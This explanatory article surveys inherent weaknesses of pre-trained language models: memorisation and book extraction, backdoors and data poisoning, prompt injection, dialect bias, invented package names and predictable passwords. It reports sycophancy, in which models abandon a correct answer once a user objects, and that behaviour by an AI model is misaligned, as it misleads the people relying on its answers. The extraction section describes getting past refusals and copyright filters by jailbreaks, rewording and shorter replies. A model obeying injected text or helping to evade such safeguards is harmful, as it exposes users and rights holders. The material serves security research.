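# Inherent vulnerabilities of pre-trained language models and how they are secured

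## What makes a weakness inherent to a pre-trained language model?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. In pre-training, the first and largest stage of its training, a large language model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of web pages, books, code and other writing. Large language models underlie chatbots, coding assistants and AI agents. Some security problems in these products are in the ordinary software around the model, such as a database or a web server. Others are inherent to the model because they come from pre-training or from the way the model receives its input, and no bug fix removes them. A pre-trained model can repeat private passages from its training text, reproduce that text's prejudices, show behaviour that an outsider planted through that text, and follow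 instructions that a stranger slipped into its input.

### The training objective

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The probability of a whole text is a product, as Cui, Wang and colleagues (2024) write in *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems*: the probability of the first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on to the end. Pre-training adjusts the model to make this product as large as possible for the texts in the collection. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and putting a minus sign in front turns it into a quantity to minimise, the loss:

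loss = −Σ log p(token | all preceding tokens)

Dividing the sum by the number of tokens gives the average loss, or cross-entropy. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose each word is one token and a half-trained model gives the following invented probabilities.

| Text so far | Next token | Probability | −ln p |
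| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | really | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| I really | like | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.01 | 4.61 |

The loss over these three predictions is 10.13, or 3.38 per token. A training step changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the loss. If the probability of "chocolate" rises from 0.01 to 0.10, the last term drops from 4.61 to 2.30. Repeating this over an enormous corpus produces most of what a model can do. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the many techniques of modern AI mostly make use of the intelligence that comes from training such a predictor.

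The loss formula has no term for truth, consent, fairness or the writer's intentions. If a corpus contains the same question 100 times, with the right answer in 70 documents and the same wrong answer in the other 30, the loss is lowest when the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.70. The average loss per document is then 0.61. A model that gave the right answer a probability of 0.99 would be more truthful, but its loss would be more than twice as high, at about 1.39. The same arithmetic applies to prejudice. If a corpus pairs a group with an insult at some rate, the model lowers its loss by matching that rate.

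With private text, the training objective can reward memorization, because grammar and general knowledge don't help predict something like a ten-digit phone number. If each digit is a token, a model that guesses evenly has a loss of 23.0 on the scale used above, while a model that has memorized the number and gives each correct digit a probability of 0.99 has a loss of 0.1. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes the loss as the number of bits needed to encode a text with the model's help, and by that measure memorizing the number saves about 33 bits each time it occurs. A document that an attacker wrote and left on the web counts toward the total loss in the same way as every other document.

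This explains why training favors learning such content, but not how much of it a model learns. A model's weights have limited capacity, and general patterns usually lower the loss more than single phone numbers do. Predictions also depend on context. A model can learn that a falsehood is common in one kind of document and rare in another, so the wording of a prompt determines whether the model repeats it. A model's prior is the set of probabilities it gives to possible outputs before a particular prompt or further training shifts them, and the prior of a freshly pre-trained model reflects its corpus.

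### From the corpus to a working product

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) divides the life of a language model system into eight stages, starting with data collection and then pre-training, which produces the base model. A base model continues text, so when given a question, it may answer it or write more questions in the same style.

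Post-training covers all the later training that turns a base model into an assistant or agent, including the safety training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests. It has three common parts:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on chosen examples of instructions with good responses.
- Preference optimisation makes the responses that people prefer more probable than the ones they reject.
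- Reinforcement learning lets the model produce its own attempts and makes the ones that earn a high score more probable.

The remaining five stages concern distribution and use. A publisher packages the weights with the code that loads them. An application may retrieve documents or stored memories and add them to the model's input. Users send prompts, the model may call tools such as a browser or a terminal, and the operator monitors and updates the system. According to Raschka, pre-training gives the model its knowledge, and post-training lets the model access it. Safety training therefore starts from a model that already has a strong prior.

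### Inherent weaknesses and software flaws

An inherent weakness is one that a correctly trained model has because of its data, its objective or its input format. For example, a model may complete a person's name with that person's real phone number. This weakness is inherent because the code works as its programmers intended, and storing the number reduced the training loss. By contrast, Cui and colleagues mention that ChatGPT once leaked users' chat histories because of a flaw in an open-source library for Redis, a database program. That flaw is not inherent to the model. It would have leaked the histories whatever model the service used, and repairing the library ends the problem.

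A weakness is harder to classify as inherent when someone has introduced it by tampering directly with the weights, because such a model is not correctly trained. But for a company that downloads the model, the effect is much the same as if the weakness had come from the training corpus, because the fault is in the weights even if the company's own software is flawless.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang hold that vulnerabilities are best understood as failures of "information flow, provenance, privilege, and state" across the whole system. They point out that a string of text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. Harm does depend on the surrounding system, but the origin of a weakness still matters because it determines which repairs could remove the weakness and which can only contain it. For example, a permission system can stop a model from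 emailing a memorised phone number, but it cannot remove the number from the weights.

### Four origins

Many of a model's weaknesses are copied from its training data, including memorised passages, social prejudices, outdated facts and insecure coding habits. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang call this passive contamination, and it can happen without anyone intending it.

An inherent weakness is distinct from active poisoning, in which an attacker writes text to make the model behave in a particular way later. One form of poisoning is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. The size of a modern corpus can dilute the attacker's text, but it also makes it impossible for people to check the whole corpus.

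A third group of weaknesses comes from the input format. Conventional secure systems keep program code and data apart, but a language model receives its developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of a fetched web page as one sequence of tokens, all in natural language. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang consider this the root cause of prompt injection, in which text in the input makes the model follow someone other than its developer or user. Markers that label passages as instructions or documents help, but they do not create a hard boundary, since the model still has to infer from the text what authority each passage has. Pre-training alone does not account for the danger, because a base model has little tendency to follow instructions. Post-training teaches it to follow them, but the shared input format does not reliably show whose instructions they are.

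Finally, a model can inherit a weakness from the base model on which its developer built it. *Threats to Pre-trained Language Models* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2022) describes two forms of this. In "portrait" transferability, whatever the base model has learned, including a backdoor, passes to the models that others fine-tune from it. In "landscape" transferability, an input that fools one fine-tuned model has a good chance of fooling another, and the chance is higher when both share a base. This applies even to models with different tasks, so text that misleads a translation model may also mislead a summariser. The paper also states that fine-tuning cannot remove an inherited backdoor, which was a strong claim to draw from attacks on models far smaller than today's. Unlike the other three origins, inheritance explains how a weakness spreads but not how the base model got it.

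### Who can act at each stage

The 2022 survey by Guo and colleagues describes a way of using language models that is now partly outdated. Most of the attacks it covers were aimed at models like BERT, which learn by filling in masked words. A company would download such a model, attach a small classifier, fine-tune the result for one job such as sorting reviews, and offer it as a service. The survey therefore considers three phases (pre-training, fine-tuning and inference) and three possible attackers (the model's publisher, the service provider and the user). Its four categories of attack are backdoors, inputs crafted to cause a wrong prediction, theft of data and theft of the model. It has no category for prompt injection or for jailbreaks, which get a model to give help it was trained to refuse.

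*New Emerged Security and Privacy of Pre-trained Model* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) sorts attacks by what the attacker changes: nothing, the input, or the model. An attacker who changes nothing can still use the answers to ordinary queries to copy the model or to test whether a given document was in its training data. Changing the input had become the most popular approach because, as Yang and colleagues explain, a large pre-trained model takes its task from the prompt, so anyone who can write in the prompt may be able to change the task. By contrast, a model built for one task offers little to an attacker who can only alter its input.

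Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list seven kinds of attacker. Five of them fit under four familiar roles, and the table shows each role's opportunities for attack. The other two are an insider with access to logs or settings, and someone who tampers with model files during distribution.

| Role | Stages | What the role controls | What an attacker in that role can try |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web author | Data collection; later, retrieval and browsing | Pages, posts, code repositories | Plant behaviour through training text; put instructions in a page that an application will fetch |
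| Model publisher | Pre-training, post-training, packaging | Corpus, weights, loading code | Release a model with a backdoor or with malicious files |
| Application builder | Fine-tuning, retrieval, tools | Fine-tuning data, hidden instructions, permissions | Weaken refusals, read private information out of users' inputs |
| User | Inference | The prompt and the number of tries | Jailbreak the model, inject instructions, recover training text, copy the model |

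The notable addition is the web author, who does not appear among the three attackers of 2022. This person has no contract with anyone in the chain and no access to the model, but can attack both when a developer collects the page for training and when a finished product reads it. Not every row requires malice. An application builder who fine-tunes a model for a harmless speciality can accidentally weaken its refusals, because the new training rewards doing the task and gives no weight to safety.

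These weaknesses are more dangerous in agents, which Hashemi Natanzi and Tang distinguish from chatbots in three ways. An agent acts with authority that its user has handed over, so a bad output can become a sent email, a payment or a command on a server. It keeps memories and half-finished plans, so one successful attack can affect later steps and sessions. It also reads web pages, tickets and emails from people its user has never met. Together these differences make the agent what security engineers call a confused deputy, because an attacker can write text that leads the agent to use its user's authority for the attacker. In their survey, they rate a public chatbot without tools as a medium priority for protection and an agent with access to email, calendar and browser as a high priority.

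*Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (2026), which deals with agents that probe computer systems for security holes, argues that attacks on a model carry over to any agent built on it, whatever the agent's architecture. It adds that if the model was compromised during pre-training, guardrails applied during use cannot fully undo the effects.

### Testing for origin

Comparing a model before and after post-training can mislead about where a weakness originated. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) studied cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgement like those found in people. One measure, scored from −1 to 1, tested for belief bias, in which prior knowledge sways a judgement about whether an argument is valid. Two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, scored close to zero, at 0.04 and −0.03. After fine-tuning,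 OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. Although the larger biases appeared only after fine-tuning, the scores alone cannot separate the effects of pre-training and fine-tuning, because the two models differed in the data used for both.

The experimenters therefore swapped the fine-tuning data, a method they call cross-tuning. They trained each base model on its own instruction data and on the other's, repeated every run with three random seeds, and scored the resulting models on 32 biases. Models with the same base had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same instruction data. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pre-training creates a latent tendency, which fine-tuning then brings out or modifies. Their main runs updated only a small set of added weights, which might favour the base model's influence. However, the models also grouped by base in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral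 that other developers had fine-tuned by updating all the weights.

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy, includes two behaviours with different origins. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found that every base model they tested deferred to a claim in the prompt, whereas abandoning a stated answer once the user objects was largely absent until post-training. Cleaning the pre-training corpus would therefore probably not fix the second behaviour.

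## How much of its training text can be recovered from a model?

In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues first demonstrated that large language models can reproduce stretches of their training data word for word, as *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) recounts. Estimates of how much they reproduce have varied widely ever since. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences, yet at least one freely downloadable model can recite almost all of a Harry Potter novel. The answer depends on which of these a researcher measures:

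- what the model has memorised, meaning the text stored in its weights, whether or not any practical prompt brings it out
- what someone can extract who already holds part of the text, such as the first half of a paragraph
- what someone can extract who does not hold the text

For privacy, extraction by strangers matters most, because a person looking for somebody's phone number rarely has the document it came from.

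### The probability of extracting a passage

The standard test takes 100 tokens of known training text, gives the model the first 50 as a prompt, and checks whether it reproduces the other 50 exactly. In early versions, the model chose the most probable token at every step. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) showed how this misses memorised text. In one example, Pythia 12B matched the training text for 36 tokens, then ranked the correct next token second and diverged from the text for the rest of the passage. Under random sampling, it had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole passage.

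Hayes and colleagues therefore use the probability p that one sample reproduces the passage, which is the product of the probabilities the model gives to its tokens. The probability that n independent samples reproduce it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^n

because (1 − p)^n is the probability that all n samples fail. Suppose a model gives each of the 50 tokens a probability of 0.95. Then p is 0.95^50, or about 0.077, and 30 samples produce the passage at least once with a probability of about 0.91. Small changes in the probability per token make a large difference.

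| Probability per token | p for 50 tokens | At least once in 30 samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.871 | 0.001 | 0.03 | about 3,000 |
| 0.90 | 0.005 | 0.14 | 580 |
| 0.95 | 0.077 | 0.91 | 38 |
| 0.99 | 0.605 | over 0.99 | 4 |

Repeated tries are a realistic threat because an attacker can often check the result, for example by calling a phone number. On a collection of Enron emails, the older test extracted 1.3% of passages from Pythia 2.8B, while sampling with no limit on tries would extract 9.04%.

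### Memorisation or a lucky guess

A good model can also complete a sentence correctly without having seen it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues measured how often this happens by testing the model OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia passages from before and after its training cutoff. The model reproduced 10-token continuations for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the passages it could not have seen, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was guesswork. With 50-token continuations, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. Researchers commonly count a match as extraction only if it is at least 50 tokens long, or about 37 words.

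The same kind of comparison shows that a model can memorise much more text than anyone could extract. For *The Da Vinci Code*, the baseline was a later book by the same author, with quotations from older works removed. A passage counted as memorised if Llama 3.1 70B, whose weights Meta has published, gave it a higher probability than any passage in the later book. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of the novel, but only 12.3% of the novel could be extracted word for word within 100,000 tries with 95% confidence. The weakest memorised passages had a p of about 10^−21. At a thousand samples a second, extracting one of them would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

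*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) measures the risk of near-verbatim copying with a search that follows several of the most probable continuations at once. This takes much less computation than repeated sampling.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models can reproduce as much as 85–90% of a copyrighted book. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that this measure counts matches as short as five words and pools them over 100 outputs per excerpt, and that the prompts contain detailed summaries of the passages. In one of the first paper's experiments, GPT-4o fine-tuned on synthetic stories still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*, which is a strong reason to distrust the 85–90% figure. But the fine-tuned models also produced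 unbroken matches of up to about 460 words, which neither guesswork nor a summary can explain. Cooper accepts that fine-tuning can bring out memorised text that a chatbot would not otherwise reproduce.

### Recovering whole books

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. The researchers moved a 100-token window through each book about 10 characters at a time and computed p for the second half of each window. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from the collection. It had memorised very little of most of the 200 books, but effectively all of *1984*. For the first Harry Potter novel, passages with a p of at least 50% covered 43% of the text, and passages with a p of at least 1% covered 91%. For *Sandman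 Slim*, a fantasy novel whose author sued Meta, the figures were 0.12% and 0.38%.

To use this method, an attacker would already need about half the book for the prompts. The experimenters therefore also gave Llama 3.1 70B just the opening words of the Harry Potter novel and let it continue from its own output, adding only chapter headings. The model produced a nearly exact copy of the book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. This was an extreme case, and it used a base model, which has had no safety training.

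In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the text of thirteen books from commercial chatbots in August and September 2025. Eleven of the books were still in copyright. Most of the thirteen were books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised heavily, so the results cannot show how much of a typical book could be recovered.

The procedure had two phases. First, the experimenters gave a model the start of a short opening passage and asked it to continue. To pass, the answer had to contain an unbroken run of words covering at least 60% of the rest of that passage. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied directly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the experimenters used a jailbreak that makes random changes to the instruction until one version works. In the second phase they repeatedly asked for more, without supplying any further text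 from the book. They counted only near-verbatim blocks of at least 100 words, in the right order. These are the results for the first Harry Potter novel, from one run per model:

| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Share of book recovered | Longest block, in words | Cost of second phase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
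| Grok 3 | none | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Most of the other runs recovered 10% of a book or less. The experimenters do not rank the models by risk because they tuned the settings separately for each one. GPT-4.1 scored low partly because it refused to continue after the first chapter, and the experimenters recovered more text from it when they restarted at each chapter.

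As a negative control, Ahmed and colleagues tried a novel published on July 31, 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs. Every model failed the first phase, which supports the method but means the control never tested the second phase. The researchers conclude that the training data contained the whole book only for the four books Claude reproduced almost completely: the Harry Potter novel, *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. For the other books, they claim only that the training data contained the recovered passages.

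Newer models also memorise training text. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* notes that OpenAI retracted SWE-Bench Verified, a widely used coding test, after finding that frontier models reproduced its solutions almost word for word.

### Limited capacity and whole novels

Whole-book extraction seems hard to reconcile with how little a model can store. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured capacity by training small models on random strings of tokens. Random strings contain no general patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them. The amount stored rose with the size of the dataset and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, or weight. This limit depends on the setup. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed a similar procedure with different models and found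 about 0.8 bits per parameter.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could store 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model of that size trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes of text. It would have roughly 0.002 bits of storage per token, so it cannot have memorised most of its corpus.

However, a model with a limited total capacity can still store a few texts completely. A model with 70 billion parameters would have room for about 250 billion bits. If a novel of 100,000 tokens takes 3 bits per token beyond what a general knowledge of English supplies, storing it takes 300,000 bits, around a millionth of the total. The low average is therefore compatible with a model storing complete novels, although this calculation extrapolates from a rate measured on models with at most 20 million parameters.

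Researchers disagree about what extraction proves. When Morris and colleagues trained models on ordinary web text with all duplicates removed, the extraction rate for training passages fell to the rate for unseen passages as the dataset grew. They attribute the remaining extraction to generalisation. Cooper and colleagues (2026) reply that near-duplicates may have contaminated the supposedly unseen text, and that a negative result for one procedure is not evidence about others. Famous books also differ from the text in this experiment because passages from them appear all over the web.

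### What raises memorisation

Models are much more likely to reproduce passages that are repeated in their training data. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) tested whether models given the start of a training passage would produce the next 50 tokens. A model called Comma did so in 0.9% of attempts when the passage occurred once in its corpus and in 48.5% when it occurred ten or more times, though the second figure is uncertain because it is based on only 26 prompts. For OLMo 3, the rate rose from 0.2% to 2.8%. Repetition also helps explain why the seven largest models in the 2025 book study all memorised the same two parts of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, since both contain famous quotations that are common online.

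Larger models usually memorise more. In the experiments by Hayes and colleagues, the older test extracted 0.76% of the Enron passages from a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters and 3.07% from one with 12 billion. But memorisation also varies widely among models of similar size. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 49.1% of *The Alchemist*, while DeepSeek and Qwen models had memorised 3.9% and 5.8%. Differences in training data and methods presumably explain much of this gap.

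Rarity also matters because memorisation helps a model most in predicting unusual strings, such as the phone number discussed earlier. These strings are most exposed to extraction when they occur many times in the training text.

A longer prompt can recover more of the training text. When Cooper and colleagues lengthened the prompt from 50 to 800 tokens, the extractable share of *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80%. The model's weights were the same in both tests, so a low extraction rate may only mean that the tester supplied too little context.

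### Proving that a text was in the training data

A long extracted passage is good evidence that the passage, or a near copy, was in the training data, but it does not show which document the passage came from. Microsoft's Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, could complete parts of an essay collection by Ta-Nehisi Coates because those parts quoted the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama.

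A membership test is used to judge whether a text was in the training data, even when the model will not reproduce it. The simplest version predicts "yes" if the model's loss on the text is below a cutoff. It works poorly on large corpora because each text has only a slight effect on the model. Morris and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of different sizes and scored the test on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The score fell from 0.96 with 19 million training examples to 0.55 with 171 million. They predict that the test will be no better than guessing for an average text in most modern models.

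*Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (Yin, Morris and colleagues, 2026) gets a stronger signal by training a copy of the model to reconstruct the texts being tested. Texts the model has seen before become easier to reconstruct. The score is the chance that the test ranks a random training text above a random one from outside the training data, so guessing would score 50%. On a hard set of Wikipedia articles, the loss test scored 45.7% and the new method 60.6%. The new method reached 92.4% on scientific papers, but all the outside papers were newer than the training papers, so it may partly have detected their age. The method also needs access to the model's weights, and a score of 60.6% is far too low to prove whether a single document was in the training data.

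### Defences and their costs

Deduplication removes repeated text before training but keeps one copy, unlike filtering, which removes unwanted text altogether. The figures on repetition suggest that deduplication should prevent much of the worst memorisation. But it is hard to do completely. Morris and colleagues started from a web corpus that had already been deduplicated with good methods, and 1–2% of their 64-token sequences were still duplicates. Deduplication can also miss a phone number that appears on many otherwise different pages. Stricter matching catches more of these cases, but it takes more computation and can remove useful repetition, such as a fact stated in the same words by several reliable sources.

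Differential privacy limits how much any one document can affect the trained model. In its simplest form, it guarantees that adding a document multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, where the developer chooses ε. Developers usually cap each document's influence on every training step and add random noise, which gives a slightly weaker guarantee. Suppose a model not trained on a passage would produce it with probability 10^−16. Even with ε = 10, which is a loose setting, training on one document that contains the passage could raise this to at most about 2 × 10^−12. But if four documents contain it, the limit becomes e^40 × 10^−16, which is more than 1 and so guarantees nothing. Differential privacy therefore needs deduplication to work well. Its main drawback is that it makes the model less capable, because the noise also hides rare facts that the developer wants the model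 to learn. Training also takes more computation, since the developer has to limit each document's influence separately.

Output filters check a model's answers and block those that match protected text. They are easy to add to a finished product, but Ahmed and colleagues got past several safeguards. Gemini's service returned empty answers with a notice about reciting copyrighted material until they changed the settings and reworded the request. Claude stopped refusing when they asked for shorter replies, and GPT-4.1 sometimes granted a request it had refused earlier. A filter also needs a searchable copy of the text it protects, and making it strict enough to catch near copies means it also blocks legitimate quotation. The memorised text stays in the weights, so a filter offers no protection once someone can download the model and run it without the filter.

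## Which biases and habits does a model take from its training text?

A model learns statistical patterns from its whole corpus, though it memorises only a small part of it word for word. Some of these patterns are prejudices about groups of people. Others are habits, such as the names a model gives to software packages or the characters it puts in a password, and an attacker who can predict a habit can exploit it.

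### How word patterns become biased answers

A chatbot can be more one-sided than its training text, depending on its temperature T, a setting that controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that in a corpus "he" follows "the engineer said that" 60% of the time and "she" follows it 40% of the time, and that a model has learned these rates. At T = 1, the chatbot writes "he" 60% of the time. At T = 0.5 the share rises to 69%, because 0.60² / (0.60² + 0.40²) = 0.69, and near T = 0 it approaches 100%.

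These associations also affect how a model handles sentences that never appeared in the corpus, because it treats words from similar contexts as similar. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) compares this with how people pick up stereotypes. People come to link a group with a trait when they repeatedly encounter the two together, whatever their stated beliefs are.

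Overt bias is bias in what a model writes about a group named in the prompt. Covert bias is bias in how a model judges people when the prompt indicates their group only indirectly, such as through dialect.

### Covert bias and safety training

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested language models for covert bias in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, using a method they call matched guise probing. They gave 12 versions of five models texts in either African American English or Standard American English, asked what the writer was like, and compared the probabilities that each model gave to words such as "lazy" and "intelligent". One text began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its counterpart began "I am so happy". The texts were 2,019 tweets with translations into standard English, along with a sample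 of unpaired tweets. No prompt mentioned race.

For GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, the five adjectives most strongly linked to African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". The same three words were among the top five that Americans chose for African Americans in studies from 1933 and 1951. Hofmann and colleagues also invented trials in which the only evidence was a text by the defendant. The models favoured conviction in 68.7% of cases when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants who had committed murder, they favoured a death sentence over a life sentence in 27.7% and 22.8% of cases respectively. No court decides cases this way, so the figures are better evidence of a learned association than of how much harm it would do in practice. Hofmann and colleagues found that a general bias against dialects or against departures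 from standard English could not explain the results.

To see what safety training changes, they compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. The table shows how favourable each model's top adjectives were, on a scale from −2 to 2.

| What the prompt contained | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A direct mention of African Americans | −0.22 | 1.05 |
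| Only text in the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The overt stereotypes became much more positive, while the change in the covert ones could have been due to chance. The two models may differ in other ways, but the result makes sense given how human feedback works. Raters judge answers to one prompt at a time, so they can spot an openly racist answer but not dialect prejudice, which shows only when someone compares the answers to two versions of a prompt.

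*Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found a similar gap with a different method. It adapted the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort words into categories. In the adapted version, a model writes one of two names or group labels after each word in a list. If it writes "Ben" after 6 of 7 office words and "Julia" after 3 of 7 wedding words, its score is 6/7 + 3/7 − 1 = 0.29. A score of 1 means complete stereotyping and 0 means none.

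Bai and colleagues' word-association test found bias for 19 of 21 stereotypes across eight safety-trained models and 33,600 prompts. GPT-4 did well on a standard bias test, correctly answering that it lacked information on 98% of ambiguous questions. Yet in one word-association answer it assigned all eight positive words to "white" and all eight negative words to "black". Because the word-association test forces a choice between two options, even a slight preference can produce a high score, so the test is a better guide to the direction of a bias than to its strength. Bai and colleagues also asked models to make decisions about invented people. GPT-4 more often recommended a Black candidate for a secretary's job and a white candidate for an executive's, and the models refused only about 20% of the decision tasks.

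### Bias in later models

Apsel and Jones repeated the word test on 15 of the stereotypes, with and without reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. These are the average scores:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 / o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

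The GPT row compares two different models, so reasoning may not account for the whole drop, but the Claude row compares one model with itself. In a second experiment, reasoning did not similarly reduce associations unrelated to social groups, such as the negative tinge "cause" has because it often appears near words like "damage". If reasoning weakened learned associations in general, it should have weakened these too. More likely, reasoning helps some models recognise a stereotype and apply what they learned in safety training, while the association itself stays in the weights.

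In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) used the same 2,019 tweet pairs and asked Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model to rate each tweet for 12 traits. When the models were given both versions of a tweet together, the gap between their ratings usually grew. For DeepSeek-V3, the average size of the effect rose by about 52%. This matters for uses such as hiring, where a model may compare applicants directly. The results on overt bias also conflict with those of Hofmann and colleagues. Naming the dialect in the prompt often made the side-by-side gap larger, although safety training is supposed to suppress this kind of bias. Both 2026 studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the bias may differ in the newest ones.

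### Invented package names

Programmers install packages, which are ready-made pieces of code, by name from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. When the probabilities a model learned from its training text do not clearly favour the right package name, it may combine likely parts into a name that sounds right but does not exist.

An attacker can ask a model many programming questions, collect the package names it invents, and register malicious packages under those names. A developer who later receives the same suggestion and follows it installs the attacker's code. This attack, called slopsquatting, requires no special access to the model or the developer. It works best when a model invents the same name repeatedly, which is more likely when its prior is concentrated on a few names.

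Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often models name software packages that do not exist, using 576,000 code samples from 16 models. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models were invented, compared with 21.7% for models with openly available weights. According to Slashdot's *AI-Generated Code Creates Major Security Risk Through 'Package Hallucinations'* (2025), 43% of the invented names recurred across queries. An earlier experiment shows that people install packages with such names. Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, describes how Bar Lanyado published a harmless package under a name that models kept inventing, and the registry recorded 30,000 downloads in three months. Automated copying can inflate download counts, so fewer than 30,000 developers may have installed it.

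In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) asked the same questions of five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, and checked the names against the live registries in November 2026.

| Model | Invented names, share of package mentions | Share of answers with at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
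| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the lowest figure in the last column partly because it declined or returned no usable code for 31.5% of the questions. The rates are close to those of the commercial models of 2024. The gap between open and closed models has disappeared in this sample, but the sample has only one open model, and smaller open models may still do much worse. An earlier version of the paper reported rates about a quarter higher, mainly because it counted correct code as wrong when a package's name differs from the name programmers use to import it.

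All five models invented the same 104 names. An attacker who registered one of these could reach customers of several companies at once, although registry rules block some of the names. Churilov estimates that collecting invented names on this scale costs about $1,160. Registrations are still uncommon. Within about six months, someone had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, and at least one of those packages contained malware. At least 23 other names that the models suggested had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

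When a coding agent tries to install a package that doesn't exist, it gets an error and can look for the right one. If an attacker has registered that name, the installation succeeds and the agent gets no error to warn it.

### Insecure code and predictable passwords

Models can also reproduce insecure ways of writing code. For example, many old tutorials paste a user's input straight into a database command, which lets an attacker add commands of their own. If this practice is common in the training text, the model is likely to repeat it. Churilov credits Pearce and colleagues with first establishing that models reproduce insecure code, using code written by the assistant GitHub Copilot. If many companies use the same model, the same flaw may appear in many of their programs, and an attacker who finds it once knows what to look for elsewhere.

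A model's habits are clear in the passwords it generates. For *Vibe Password Generation*, the security company Irregular asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a password in 50 separate conversations and got only 30 different passwords, one of which came up 18 times. GPT-5.2 began nearly all of its passwords with "v", and Gemini 3 Flash began almost half of its passwords with "K" or "k".

Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is, in bits:

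H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over all possible passwords and p is the probability of each. A secure generator that picks 16 characters evenly from a set of 70 has 70^16 equally likely results, so its entropy is 16 × log₂ 70, or about 98 bits. A guess has a chance of about 3 in 10^30 of being right.

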